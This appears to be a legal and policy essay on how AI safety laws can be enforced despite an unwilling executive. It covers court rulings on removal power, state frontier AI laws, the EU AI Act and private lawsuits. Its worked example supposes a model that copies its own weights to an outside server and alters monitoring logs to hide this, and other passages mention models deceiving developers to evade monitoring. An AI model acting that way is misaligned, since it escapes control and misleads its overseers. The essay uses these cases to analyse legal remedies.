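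More than 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, many through a paid resignation programme, and the officials who remain have less protection than before. In February 2026 the government's personnel office completed a rule that lets the president move an estimated 50,000 jobs that influence policy into a category without the usual safeguards against dismissal. An official who recommends whether to suspend AI models would be an obvious candidate for this category. Other career employees can still appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the president can remove the board's members without cause. The D.C. Circuit ruled this way in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case (DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The administration has also fired immigration judges, who work for the Justice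 Department, despite a backlog of millions of cases (Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*).

We cannot tell from these episodes how often officials refuse, because public resignations make the news, while officials who quietly delay or follow unlawful instructions usually do not.

Refusal is also much better at stopping a government from acting than at making it act. If the White House wanted to punish a developer by holding its chip shipments, customs officers could refuse to hold them. But non-enforcement needs hardly anyone's help. If the Commerce Secretary will not sign an emergency order suspending a model, no engineer can sign it for her, and a mass resignation in protest would only leave the regulator with fewer staff.

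### *Trump v. Slaughter*

An official who can block an unlawful order may also be able to block a lawful one, and voters cannot remove that official. Concern about unaccountable officials is central to *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided six to three on June 29, 2026.

The case was about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had let presidents remove its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a unanimous Court had upheld the same protection, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The Court overruled that decision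 in *Slaughter*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot execute the laws alone and so must be able to dismiss those who do it for him. He argued that the First Congress accepted this in 1789 when it created the first departments. He also argued that having one president in charge lets voters know whom to blame when power is used badly, "and whom to fire". He thought that protecting independent commissioners from the president tends to make them answer to Congress instead, so they are not free of politics.

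Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that continuity and impartiality are also constitutional values, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had worked out a balance. She argued that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC because they chose its chair, could use the budget process to shape its policies, and could remove a commissioner who neglected the job. She cited Justice Joseph Story's fear that an unchecked removal power would turn officials into the president's "mere tools and creatures". She also pointed out that a president can now defeat a rule requiring members from both parties by firing every member from the other party. The FTC had two commissioners left when she wrote.

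Roberts's argument works best where voters can see what an agency does. They would rarely hear that a Commerce Secretary had ignored a verifier's warning about a model, so they would not know there was anyone to blame. But under the older arrangement, a protected commissioner who disliked an AI safety law could drag out its enforcement for years, and a president who wanted it enforced would have to prove neglect of duty to remove the commissioner.

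The ruling makes little difference to the three AI bills of 2026, because they rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could already dismiss. But it rules out the obvious improvement on those bills, an independent AI commission with the power to halt a model. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have given the old agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Congress would now write an AI statute knowing that the president will control any agency it empowers.

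### *Trump v. Cook*

The same day, the Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she fights her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her for allegedly committing mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports the majority's holdings that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause, that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to answer, and that a judge may keep the governor in office during the lawsuit. The justices did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true or serious enough to justify removal.

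Roberts, who wrote both opinions, based the exception on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, created in 1791 and 1816, also operated at a distance from the president, and he saw the Federal Reserve as their descendant. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why the same reasoning should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy.

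An AI regulator has no such founding-era predecessor. Its supporters could argue that decisions about dangerous models need protection from politics at least as much as decisions about interest rates do. They would probably lose, because the exception depends on what the founding generation did, not on how much an agency needs independence.

### Which independent AI regulators remain lawful

Congress can still protect a regulator from the president if the regulator exercises no executive power. The Court's view is that executive power includes making rules that bind private parties, deciding cases against them, and suing them on the government's behalf. It contrasted these with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress do its own work. That distinction allows several designs for a protected regulator, but each has a large gap.

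| Design | What it could do | What it could not do | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Test models, publish results, recommend a halt | Order a halt or impose a fine | Stronger if it serves Congress, uncertain inside the executive branch |
| Body under Congress | Investigate developers and check the Commerce Department's work for Congress | Make binding rules or sue | Strong while it only informs Congress |
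| Court-appointed monitor | Tell a judge whether an agency has obeyed an order | Start work before someone sues | Strong as a judge's assistant, doubtful as an independent prosecutor |
| Private auditor | Inspect a developer and report | Use government powers | Strong, though the president must control a public board that regulates auditors |

Even an advisory body may be vulnerable to the president, depending on where it sits in government. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies the ruling may change, although its task is to investigate chemical disasters. If Congress put an AI testing institute inside the executive branch, a president might claim the power to fire its head and leave the job empty.

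Putting it under Congress would help. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) lists legislative branch agencies among the bodies that may escape the rule, but this is not settled. Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court has let her keep working while she sues, but has not ruled on who is right.

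O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with permanent experts, secure computers and staff cleared to see classified systems. The majority and minority parties would each have their own staff, and some nonpartisan staff would serve both. The office is designed to examine the government's own AI, but its experts could also check whether the Commerce Department was testing developers' models properly. Because the minority would have its own experts, a majority loyal to the president could not easily hide a bad finding. But a developer might refuse to cooperate, and the criminal penalty for defying a congressional subpoena depends on the Justice Department bringing charges.

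A court-appointed monitor could have more force. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court upheld protection from removal for an independent counsel, a prosecutor whom a panel of judges chose to investigate senior officials. *Slaughter* did not overrule that case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a president could now remove such a person directly. A special master who only advises a judge about compliance is less exposed to removal by the president, because that work belongs to the court.

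Private auditors avoid the removal problem because they hold no government office, but the body that supervises them may not. In 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the firms that audit public companies, and gave its members two layers of protection from removal by the president. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down one layer and left the board and its powers in place, as it usually does when it finds such a protection unlawful. If Congress gave an independent AI commission the power to halt models, the Court could end the commission's independence and leave that power under the president's control. Congress should therefore write into the statute what happens if the protection fails, for example by letting state officials enforce the same duties.

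The Congressional Research Service also lists procedural limits that may survive, such as requiring a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before an agency acts. These would make it harder for a president to use an AI regulator against a company he or she dislikes, but easier to leave the law unenforced. If a commission needs three members to act, a president can stop it from acting by firing members until two remain.

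### When software does the officials' work

All these designs still need people in the agencies to carry out the law, and the government has begun to replace some of them with software. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then under Elon Musk, ran sensitive agency data through AI to look for savings. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) quotes an official who followed the group's work and told the Washington Post that the aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), a catalogue by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, gives examples of AI use from across the executive branch.

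O'Keefe argues that replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI removes an important check on the president. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to uphold the Constitution, and much less legal protection than the president if they break the law, so they have strong reasons to resist abuses. An agency could build its AI to obey every instruction, and the threat of prison or disgrace would not deter it. One system might also do the work of a whole department.

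An unlawful plan is less likely to meet resistance if it needs fewer officials. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan needs forty officials and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing openly or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 percent. If software does most of the work and the plan needs only three people, the chance falls to about 14 percent. Real officials influence each other, so the first figure could be much too high in an agency where everyone is afraid, but the chance clearly still falls as fewer officials are needed.

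AI would also make legalistic noncompliance easier. In the foreign aid dispute, the speed of the cancellations made officials' claim of individual review hard to believe. A language model could write a separate, plausible justification for every cancellation overnight. An applicant trying to prove that the Commerce Department had rejected AI verifiers without reviewing them would then face a long and apparently careful file.

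*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models how a system built to prevent abuse can end up helping it. In the model, an AI system checks each proposed government action against standard criteria, passes or flags it, and keeps a record. At first this improves oversight, because officials can no longer get away with clearly illegal actions. After that, making the criteria more uniform mostly helps a later government learn which of the many legally arguable actions will pass. Its staff can keep revising a request until the system approves it, whereas before they would have had to persuade many officials who might disagree or leak. A formal model can show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen.

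*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument beyond individual officials by comparing an automated state to one that is funded by oil and pays less attention to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. A government that did not need people's work either would have less reason to care what they wanted. This would weaken both its own staff and the elites who might coordinate against it.

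### Keeping a check on automated government

O'Keefe has argued before that government AI should be built to follow the law. An AI system that handled detention transfers, for example, could refuse to move anyone a judge had ordered to stay. He accepts that this is not enough, because laws have gaps and a capable system will be good at finding them. Someone must also decide which reading of the law to build in. Appeals judges disagreed, for instance, about whether Judge Boasberg's order covered planes already in the air. An agency would presumably choose the reading it preferred.

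He also proposes that Congress ban AI from certain sensitive work, except for systems it has specifically approved. He suggests that the ban cover criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To get approval, the president would have to describe the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. The process would resemble Senate confirmation of senior officials, except that both houses would have to pass an ordinary law. Narrow AI tools and the testing of new systems would be exempt.

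Congressional gridlock helps this proposal somewhat, because a system stays banned until Congress acts. Officials and suppliers who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, but enforcement is again the weak point because the Justice Department would have to prosecute them. Suppliers might still hesitate, as Apple and Google did over TikTok, because a later administration could prosecute them. O'Keefe's list does not include the Commerce Department's work on AI safety, so unless Congress added it, an administration could replace the department's inspectors with an obedient AI system.

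Developers could also build refusal into their models, as Anthropic did with its two limits. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling lets the Pentagon treat such limits as a supply chain risk, so developers have good reason to want Congress to require them.

A serious objection to worrying about the loss of human officials is that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people are, as Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. An agency that finds a fault in its software can fix it everywhere at once. Courts already require agencies to give their real reasons for a decision, and he suggests that tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning might eventually provide better evidence of those reasons than officials' own accounts. *AI Use by the US Government*, published on Schneier on Security, observes that some complaints about government AI are really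 complaints about the policy it carries out.

The detention cases support this objection. Many of the violations were missed deadlines, and Judge Schiltz attributed most of those he saw to incompetence. Software that read each order, recorded the deadline and warned the right person could probably have prevented many of these. It would not have stopped an official who had decided to disobey, and a fully automated system might have carried out that decision without anyone objecting.

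In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects highly capable AI to both strengthen and undermine institutions that depend on the rule of law. Its effect on compliance with court orders may depend on which tasks the government automates. Software could track deadlines and draft filings, while every transfer, redaction or certificate of inspection still required the signature of a named official who was legally protected for refusing. Senator Schiff's proposed HALO Act takes a similar approach to weapons. According to Gizmodo, it would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, require detailed records of the decision, and protect whistleblowers.

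## Enforcement by US states and the European Union

A protected federal official can refuse to sign a false inspection report but cannot make a department enforce a law that its secretary wants to ignore. State officials and the European Commission do not work for the president. Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that break the EU's rules for the most general AI models.

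### The three state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) came first, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They put the heavier duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

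A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must not make materially false statements about any of this. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents.

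| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and yearly audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
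| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Filing required to operate in the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, and they can sue | None | Yes |

All three laws require a report within 24 hours if someone might imminently die or suffer serious injury. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

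These laws are modest. Developers write the frameworks that the states hold them to, and a vague framework is hard to break. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the states' most ambitious proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. New York's legislature cut the RAISE Act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In California and Illinois, the main penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers.

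The California and Illinois laws also define a critical safety incident more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. The federal bill would require developers to report that a model's weights had escaped, while the state laws count an escape only if it results in death or injury. The state laws do cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

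### From a breach to a judgment in California

Suppose a developer in San Francisco finds that a model it uses for internal research copied its own weights to an outside server and altered the monitoring logs to hide this. Nobody is hurt, so the copying alone does not trigger California's reporting duty, but the altered logs probably do. The company has 15 days to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. It tells nobody, and keeps stating publicly that it follows its safety framework, in which it promises to suspend any model that tampers with its monitoring.

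On the fortieth day, an engineer who works on these risks tells the state attorney general. SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate against her. If it fires her, she can ask a state court to order the company to stop retaliating, and that order stays in force while the company appeals. California's attorney general is elected, so neither the governor nor the president can dismiss him for taking the case.

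California's attorney general subpoenas the logs and sues the company in state court for three violations: failing to report, violating its own safety framework, and making a false statement about that framework. The company would probably prefer a federal court, but it cannot move the case there just because it plans to argue that federal law overrides SB 53. It has to make that argument to the California judge first. If the judge rules for the state and the company doesn't pay, a county sheriff can seize money from its bank accounts. The US Supreme Court could eventually hear an appeal on a question of federal law.

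No step needs the Justice Department, the US marshals or the Commerce Department. The president cannot pardon the company, because the pardon power covers only offences against the United States.

The weak part of SB 53 is its penalty. Three violations would cost a company at most $3 million, which one with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about every 80 minutes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws do not clearly limit how many violations a state can find in one day, so the total might be higher. SB 53 also gives the attorney general no power to suspend a model. He could probably ask for an injunction under California's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. A company that disobeyed the injunction would face growing fines for contempt.

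### What a president can do about it

The Trump administration has opposed most state regulation of AI. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such regulation in court. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order Targeting State Regulation*, the order also gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws, and directed the federal communications and consumer protection agencies to look for ways to override them.

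An executive order that only states the president's preferred policy does not cancel a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, must rest on the Constitution, a federal statute or a rule that a statute authorises. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, before a state law is blocked, the Commerce Department must refer it to the Justice Department, which must sue and obtain an injunction from a court.

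The Justice Department set up the task force in January. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over a law on discrimination by algorithms. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to discriminate. The department did not immediately respond when asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In August it also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

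Colorado's legislature replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, contends that the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado legislators had already been trying to amend the law, so the lawsuits may have mattered less than the timing suggests. But a state can give up much of a law to avoid a long case, even one it might win.

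The argument against Colorado would not work against the three frontier laws, which have nothing to do with race or sex. A challenge based on the burden on interstate commerce also looks weak after the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld California's rules on pork from other states. The First Amendment is a more serious threat. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and similar content, because it forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against having to publish a safety framework, but would have more trouble challenging a requirement to report incidents confidentially. A company can bring this challenge in federal court before the state sues it, with or without help from the Justice Department.

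In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind judges, and since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A developer could still cite the statement to a judge or use it to persuade a nervous state legislature.

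The executive can also put pressure on states by withholding money. The December order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion federal broadband programme. States can argue that only Congress can attach such a condition to a grant, and that it must do so clearly. Even if a state won that argument, it would depend on federal officials to release the money, and they might disobey the court. The funding dispute would not stop the state's attorney general from suing a developer, though it might make the governor want to avoid such a suit.

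Contracts may be the executive's easiest route around California's SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A Pentagon contract could forbid a developer to tell anyone outside the department about incidents involving the military version of its model, and the developer would then not have to report them to California. A developer that disliked reporting might sign willingly. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

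Even without such a clause, a developer could claim that its federal work is immune from state law. States cannot regulate the federal government directly or single out its contractors. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington state law that made it easier only for federal contract workers at one nuclear site to claim compensation for illness. A general law that covers every large developer is more likely to survive such a challenge, and the army's use of a chatbot sold to the public does not make it federal property. But a contractor that can show it was acting under federal direction may move the state's case to a federal court, which delays the case even if the state wins there.

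### Preemption by Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws, and it considered doing so in 2025. An early version of that year's budget law would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general objected, a five-year compromise failed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

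Later proposals have been narrower. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have blocked only state laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it would have affected the three frontier laws most. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption clause made it worse than nothing as written. The July text of the FRONTIER Act kept a ban on some new state duties but dropped the draft's three-year limit.

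Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July text would displace state law immediately, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to set up. Preemption takes effect when the president signs the bill, without any action by the Commerce Department, but the reporting channel and the licences for verifiers exist only if the department creates them. An unwilling administration could therefore remove the state rules by signing the bill and then leave much of the replacement permanently unbuilt.

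Trahan's revision of November 19 would remove most of this danger. It uses floor preemption, under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one does. The federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one, while a stricter rule in another state would stand. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who decides which law is "more protective", since a state law might require faster reports of fewer kinds of incident. Judges could settle such disputes, but slowly. If Congress gave the decision to the Commerce Secretary, a hostile secretary could declare every state law weaker. Congress could also suspend preemption whenever the federal system was not working, using a test that courts could easily apply, such as whether the reporting channel was open and at least one verifier held a licence.

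In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for a federal AI law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). That same month, US Attorney General Todd Blanche opposed new AI laws (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But any bill they pass must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out.

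The state laws already include a mild form of cooperation with Washington that could go wrong in a similar way. California may accept a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own. A developer that opts in reports under the federal rule, which need not require it to tell California anything. If the federal agency then stopped reading the reports, California would lose its source of information. California could still sue, because breaking the federal rule would also break SB 53, and it could withdraw its approval if the federal rule itself became weaker.

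### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

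The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the penalty in the California example. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

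In November 2025 the Commission proposed the delay that attracted the most attention in Europe. It would postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The proposal did not change the date when enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models begins.

A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. If it loses and still refuses to pay, national courts collect the money from its European assets. A government that hosted the developer's headquarters might be reluctant to help, but the EU can fine governments that disobey its courts. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring a ruling about its judges. Poland refused, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funding.

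The American president has no formal role in this enforcement, but he can retaliate against it. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That month the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned large technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy to satisfy European law might break American law. At the start of September the European Commission delayed a competition fine on Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine later that week. In December the European Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, and the US government then barred a former European commissioner and four other Europeans from entering the country.

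So pressure has delayed European enforcement and made it harder, but has not stopped it in the cases that became public. We can't count the investigations that the Commission decided not to open. Such decisions are hard to detect under the AI Act because only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it can choose whether to fine anyone. A panel of independent scientists can send it formal warnings, and companies that build on a model can complain, but neither can make it act. An ordinary European who sued it for doing nothing would almost certainly lose, much as the prisoners did in *Heckler v. Chaney*. Europe's law therefore depends on the Commission's willingness to enforce it, though not on the American executive's.

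### Conflicting rules, small budgets and companies that leave

Three states have frontier AI safety laws so far, and the laws are nearly the same. They therefore give little support to opponents of state regulation who argue that developers cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model emerging from the three laws. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states, and California and Illinois have both barred their cities from adding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. The opponents' argument is stronger against the much larger number of state laws on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes. It could also become true of frontier safety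 if other states wrote their own definitions. New York's reduced penalties show that state laws can become more alike because the stricter one is weakened.

State budgets are a more serious worry. California's SB 53 gave the job of receiving incident reports to an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and provided no funding. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their programmes, so their offices need not compete with other state services for money. New York also put its office inside a department that already supervises banks and insurers. The fees should cover staff to read reports, but they may not cover a long lawsuit over whether a company followed its own framework, against a company that could spend many times more than the state. Since the state can recover at most a few million dollars, an attorney general would have to bring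 such a case on principle rather than for the money.

A state attorney general may also not care whether a company breaks the law. All three laws leave civil penalties to an attorney general, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out suits by private people. So in each state, as in the federal government, a single official can decline to act. Having three states helps, because if each had an even chance of pursuing a serious breach and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 87.5 percent. But all three states usually elect Democrats, so their decisions will not be independent. They may be eager to act when a Republican president refuses to enforce a safety law, and less so when the president is from their own party. A similar law in a large Republican state would therefore make enforcement more likely than a fourth one in a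 Democratic state would.

A developer could also escape a law by leaving the place that passed it. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handles images as well as text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Such withdrawals hurt Europeans, which limits how far the Commission can push. Leaving California, New York and Illinois would be much harder, because about 72 million people, a fifth of the country, live there, and several leading developers have their headquarters and much of their staff in California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that these states' laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply to any frontier model that people in those states can use. A company is much more likely to ask Washington to override these laws than to give up those customers.

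## Private lawsuits against AI developers

Private plaintiffs can sue a developer even if every attorney general declines to. Courts can also compel a company much more easily than an agency. A judge can impose contempt fines on a company, which would be hard to collect from an agency, and can seize the company's bank accounts. The company's lenders and insurers will press it to comply.

### Collecting from a company

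Suppose a hospital wins $40 million in a California court from a developer whose AI agent shut down its computers. The hospital can collect the money without any federal official taking part. Its lawyers get a writ from the court clerk, and the sheriff serves it on the developer's bank, which must hand over the money or risk becoming liable for it. To delay payment during an appeal, the developer normally has to post a bond for more than the judgment.

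If the hospital had sued in federal court, the US marshals, who work under the attorney general, would normally serve the writ. But the judge can appoint someone else to serve it, and most states let the winner file a federal judgment in state court and have the sheriff enforce it. An attorney general who held the marshals back would delay collection but probably wouldn't save the company from having to pay.

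A hostile executive has a better chance of interfering before the judgment than after it. The Justice Department can argue on the company's side, as it did for xAI in Colorado. It can also tell the court that the case would expose state secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit on that ground. The defendant was a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning the flights on which the CIA sent prisoners to be tortured abroad. A developer whose model runs on classified networks might get the same protection, though the government would find it hard to claim secrecy for an accident involving a public chatbot.

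The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might also shield developers from lawsuits. It protects companies from damages for what they do to comply with an order under the act. If a president used the act to order a developer to keep supplying a dangerous model, people harmed by the model might recover nothing.

### Negligence

A person already harmed by an AI system can usually sue without any AI statute. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 that courts still cite. It requires a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose another month of testing would cost $50 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing would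 prevent $100 million in losses on average, so skipping it would be negligent under this test.

Negligence law can also give a statute effect when no official enforces it. In many states, including California, breaking a safety law counts as evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. A developer that skipped a required test could therefore have to pay damages in a private lawsuit years after the Commerce Department closed its case, unless Congress prohibited this.

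Negligence suits can leave much of the damage uncompensated. Victims may not know which model harmed them, since the developer holds the logs. Courts also seldom award compensation for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, California's supreme court held that local businesses could not sue over the customers they had lost. If an AI agent shut down a payment system, most of the damage might be purely financial too. A developer's own customers may also have agreed in its terms of service to resolve disputes through private arbitration.

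Damages also come only after the harm, and because a company can't pay more than it has, the threat of damages is weakest for the worst accidents. According to a complaint against Anthropic, the company told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

### Suing over a broken statute

Congress can write a private right of action into a law, which lets people or groups sue those who break the law. The political scientist Sean Farhang found that Congress has tended to do this when it distrusted the president who would otherwise enforce the law. Congress has to state the right explicitly, because courts now rarely infer one from a statute that does not mention it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no private right of action, though the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable to people their models harm.

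Copyright law shows how much a private right to sue can cost an AI company. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. That is 500 times the $3 million that California could collect for three violations of SB 53. The authors had a strong position because the Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, plus lawyers' fees, without proof of the author's losses. The settlement pays about $3,000 a work. Publishers Weekly's *Authors file new lawsuit against AI companies seeking more money* reports that some writers rejected it and sued six companies for the maximum.

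An AI safety law could set a fixed sum in the same way, but copying a book injures its owner, while the risk that a model will escape does not injure anyone in particular. Plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury, and Congress cannot waive that requirement. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose files had gone to other businesses. It refused them to the rest because a risk of harm that had never come true was not enough for damages. The Court accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk could justify an injunction.

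Publication duties are easier for private people to enforce. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue because they were denied information about a lobbying organisation's finances that they argued the law required it to disclose. If Congress required each developer to publish its audits and let researchers sue for them, a university laboratory would probably have standing, though it might now have to show how the missing audit hindered its work. The court's order would then bind the developer rather than an agency.

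State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 a violation, and the state's supreme court held in 2019 that they do not have to show any further harm. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million. Illinois chose not to include a similar right to sue in its frontier AI law.

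### Citizen suits

Environmental law has the best-developed remedy for when an agency won't enforce the law. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens can sue a polluter after giving the company and the government 60 days' notice. They can win an injunction and legal fees, as well as penalties that go to the US Treasury. Environmental groups began using this power heavily in the early 1980s, when enforcement fell under President Ronald Reagan. The cases were cheap to prepare because the groups could find violations in the public reports that factories had to file on their discharges. Under the state AI laws, reports of safety incidents are mostly confidential, which would make violations much harder to find.

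Citizens cannot sue if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation, and one company tried to use this rule to block a lawsuit. In 1992 Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, whose incinerator in South Carolina was releasing mercury into a river. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue Laidlaw first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. On the last day of the notice period, Laidlaw settled with the state for $100,000. A judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and let the group's case proceed.

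The Supreme Court upheld an environmental group's standing to sue in 2000 because its members had stopped swimming and fishing in a river for fear of pollution, even though the trial judge had found no proven harm to the environment. It is less clear who could show a similar injury when an AI developer skips a safety test. A company whose systems an AI agent has already attacked would probably have standing, but most of the public would not.

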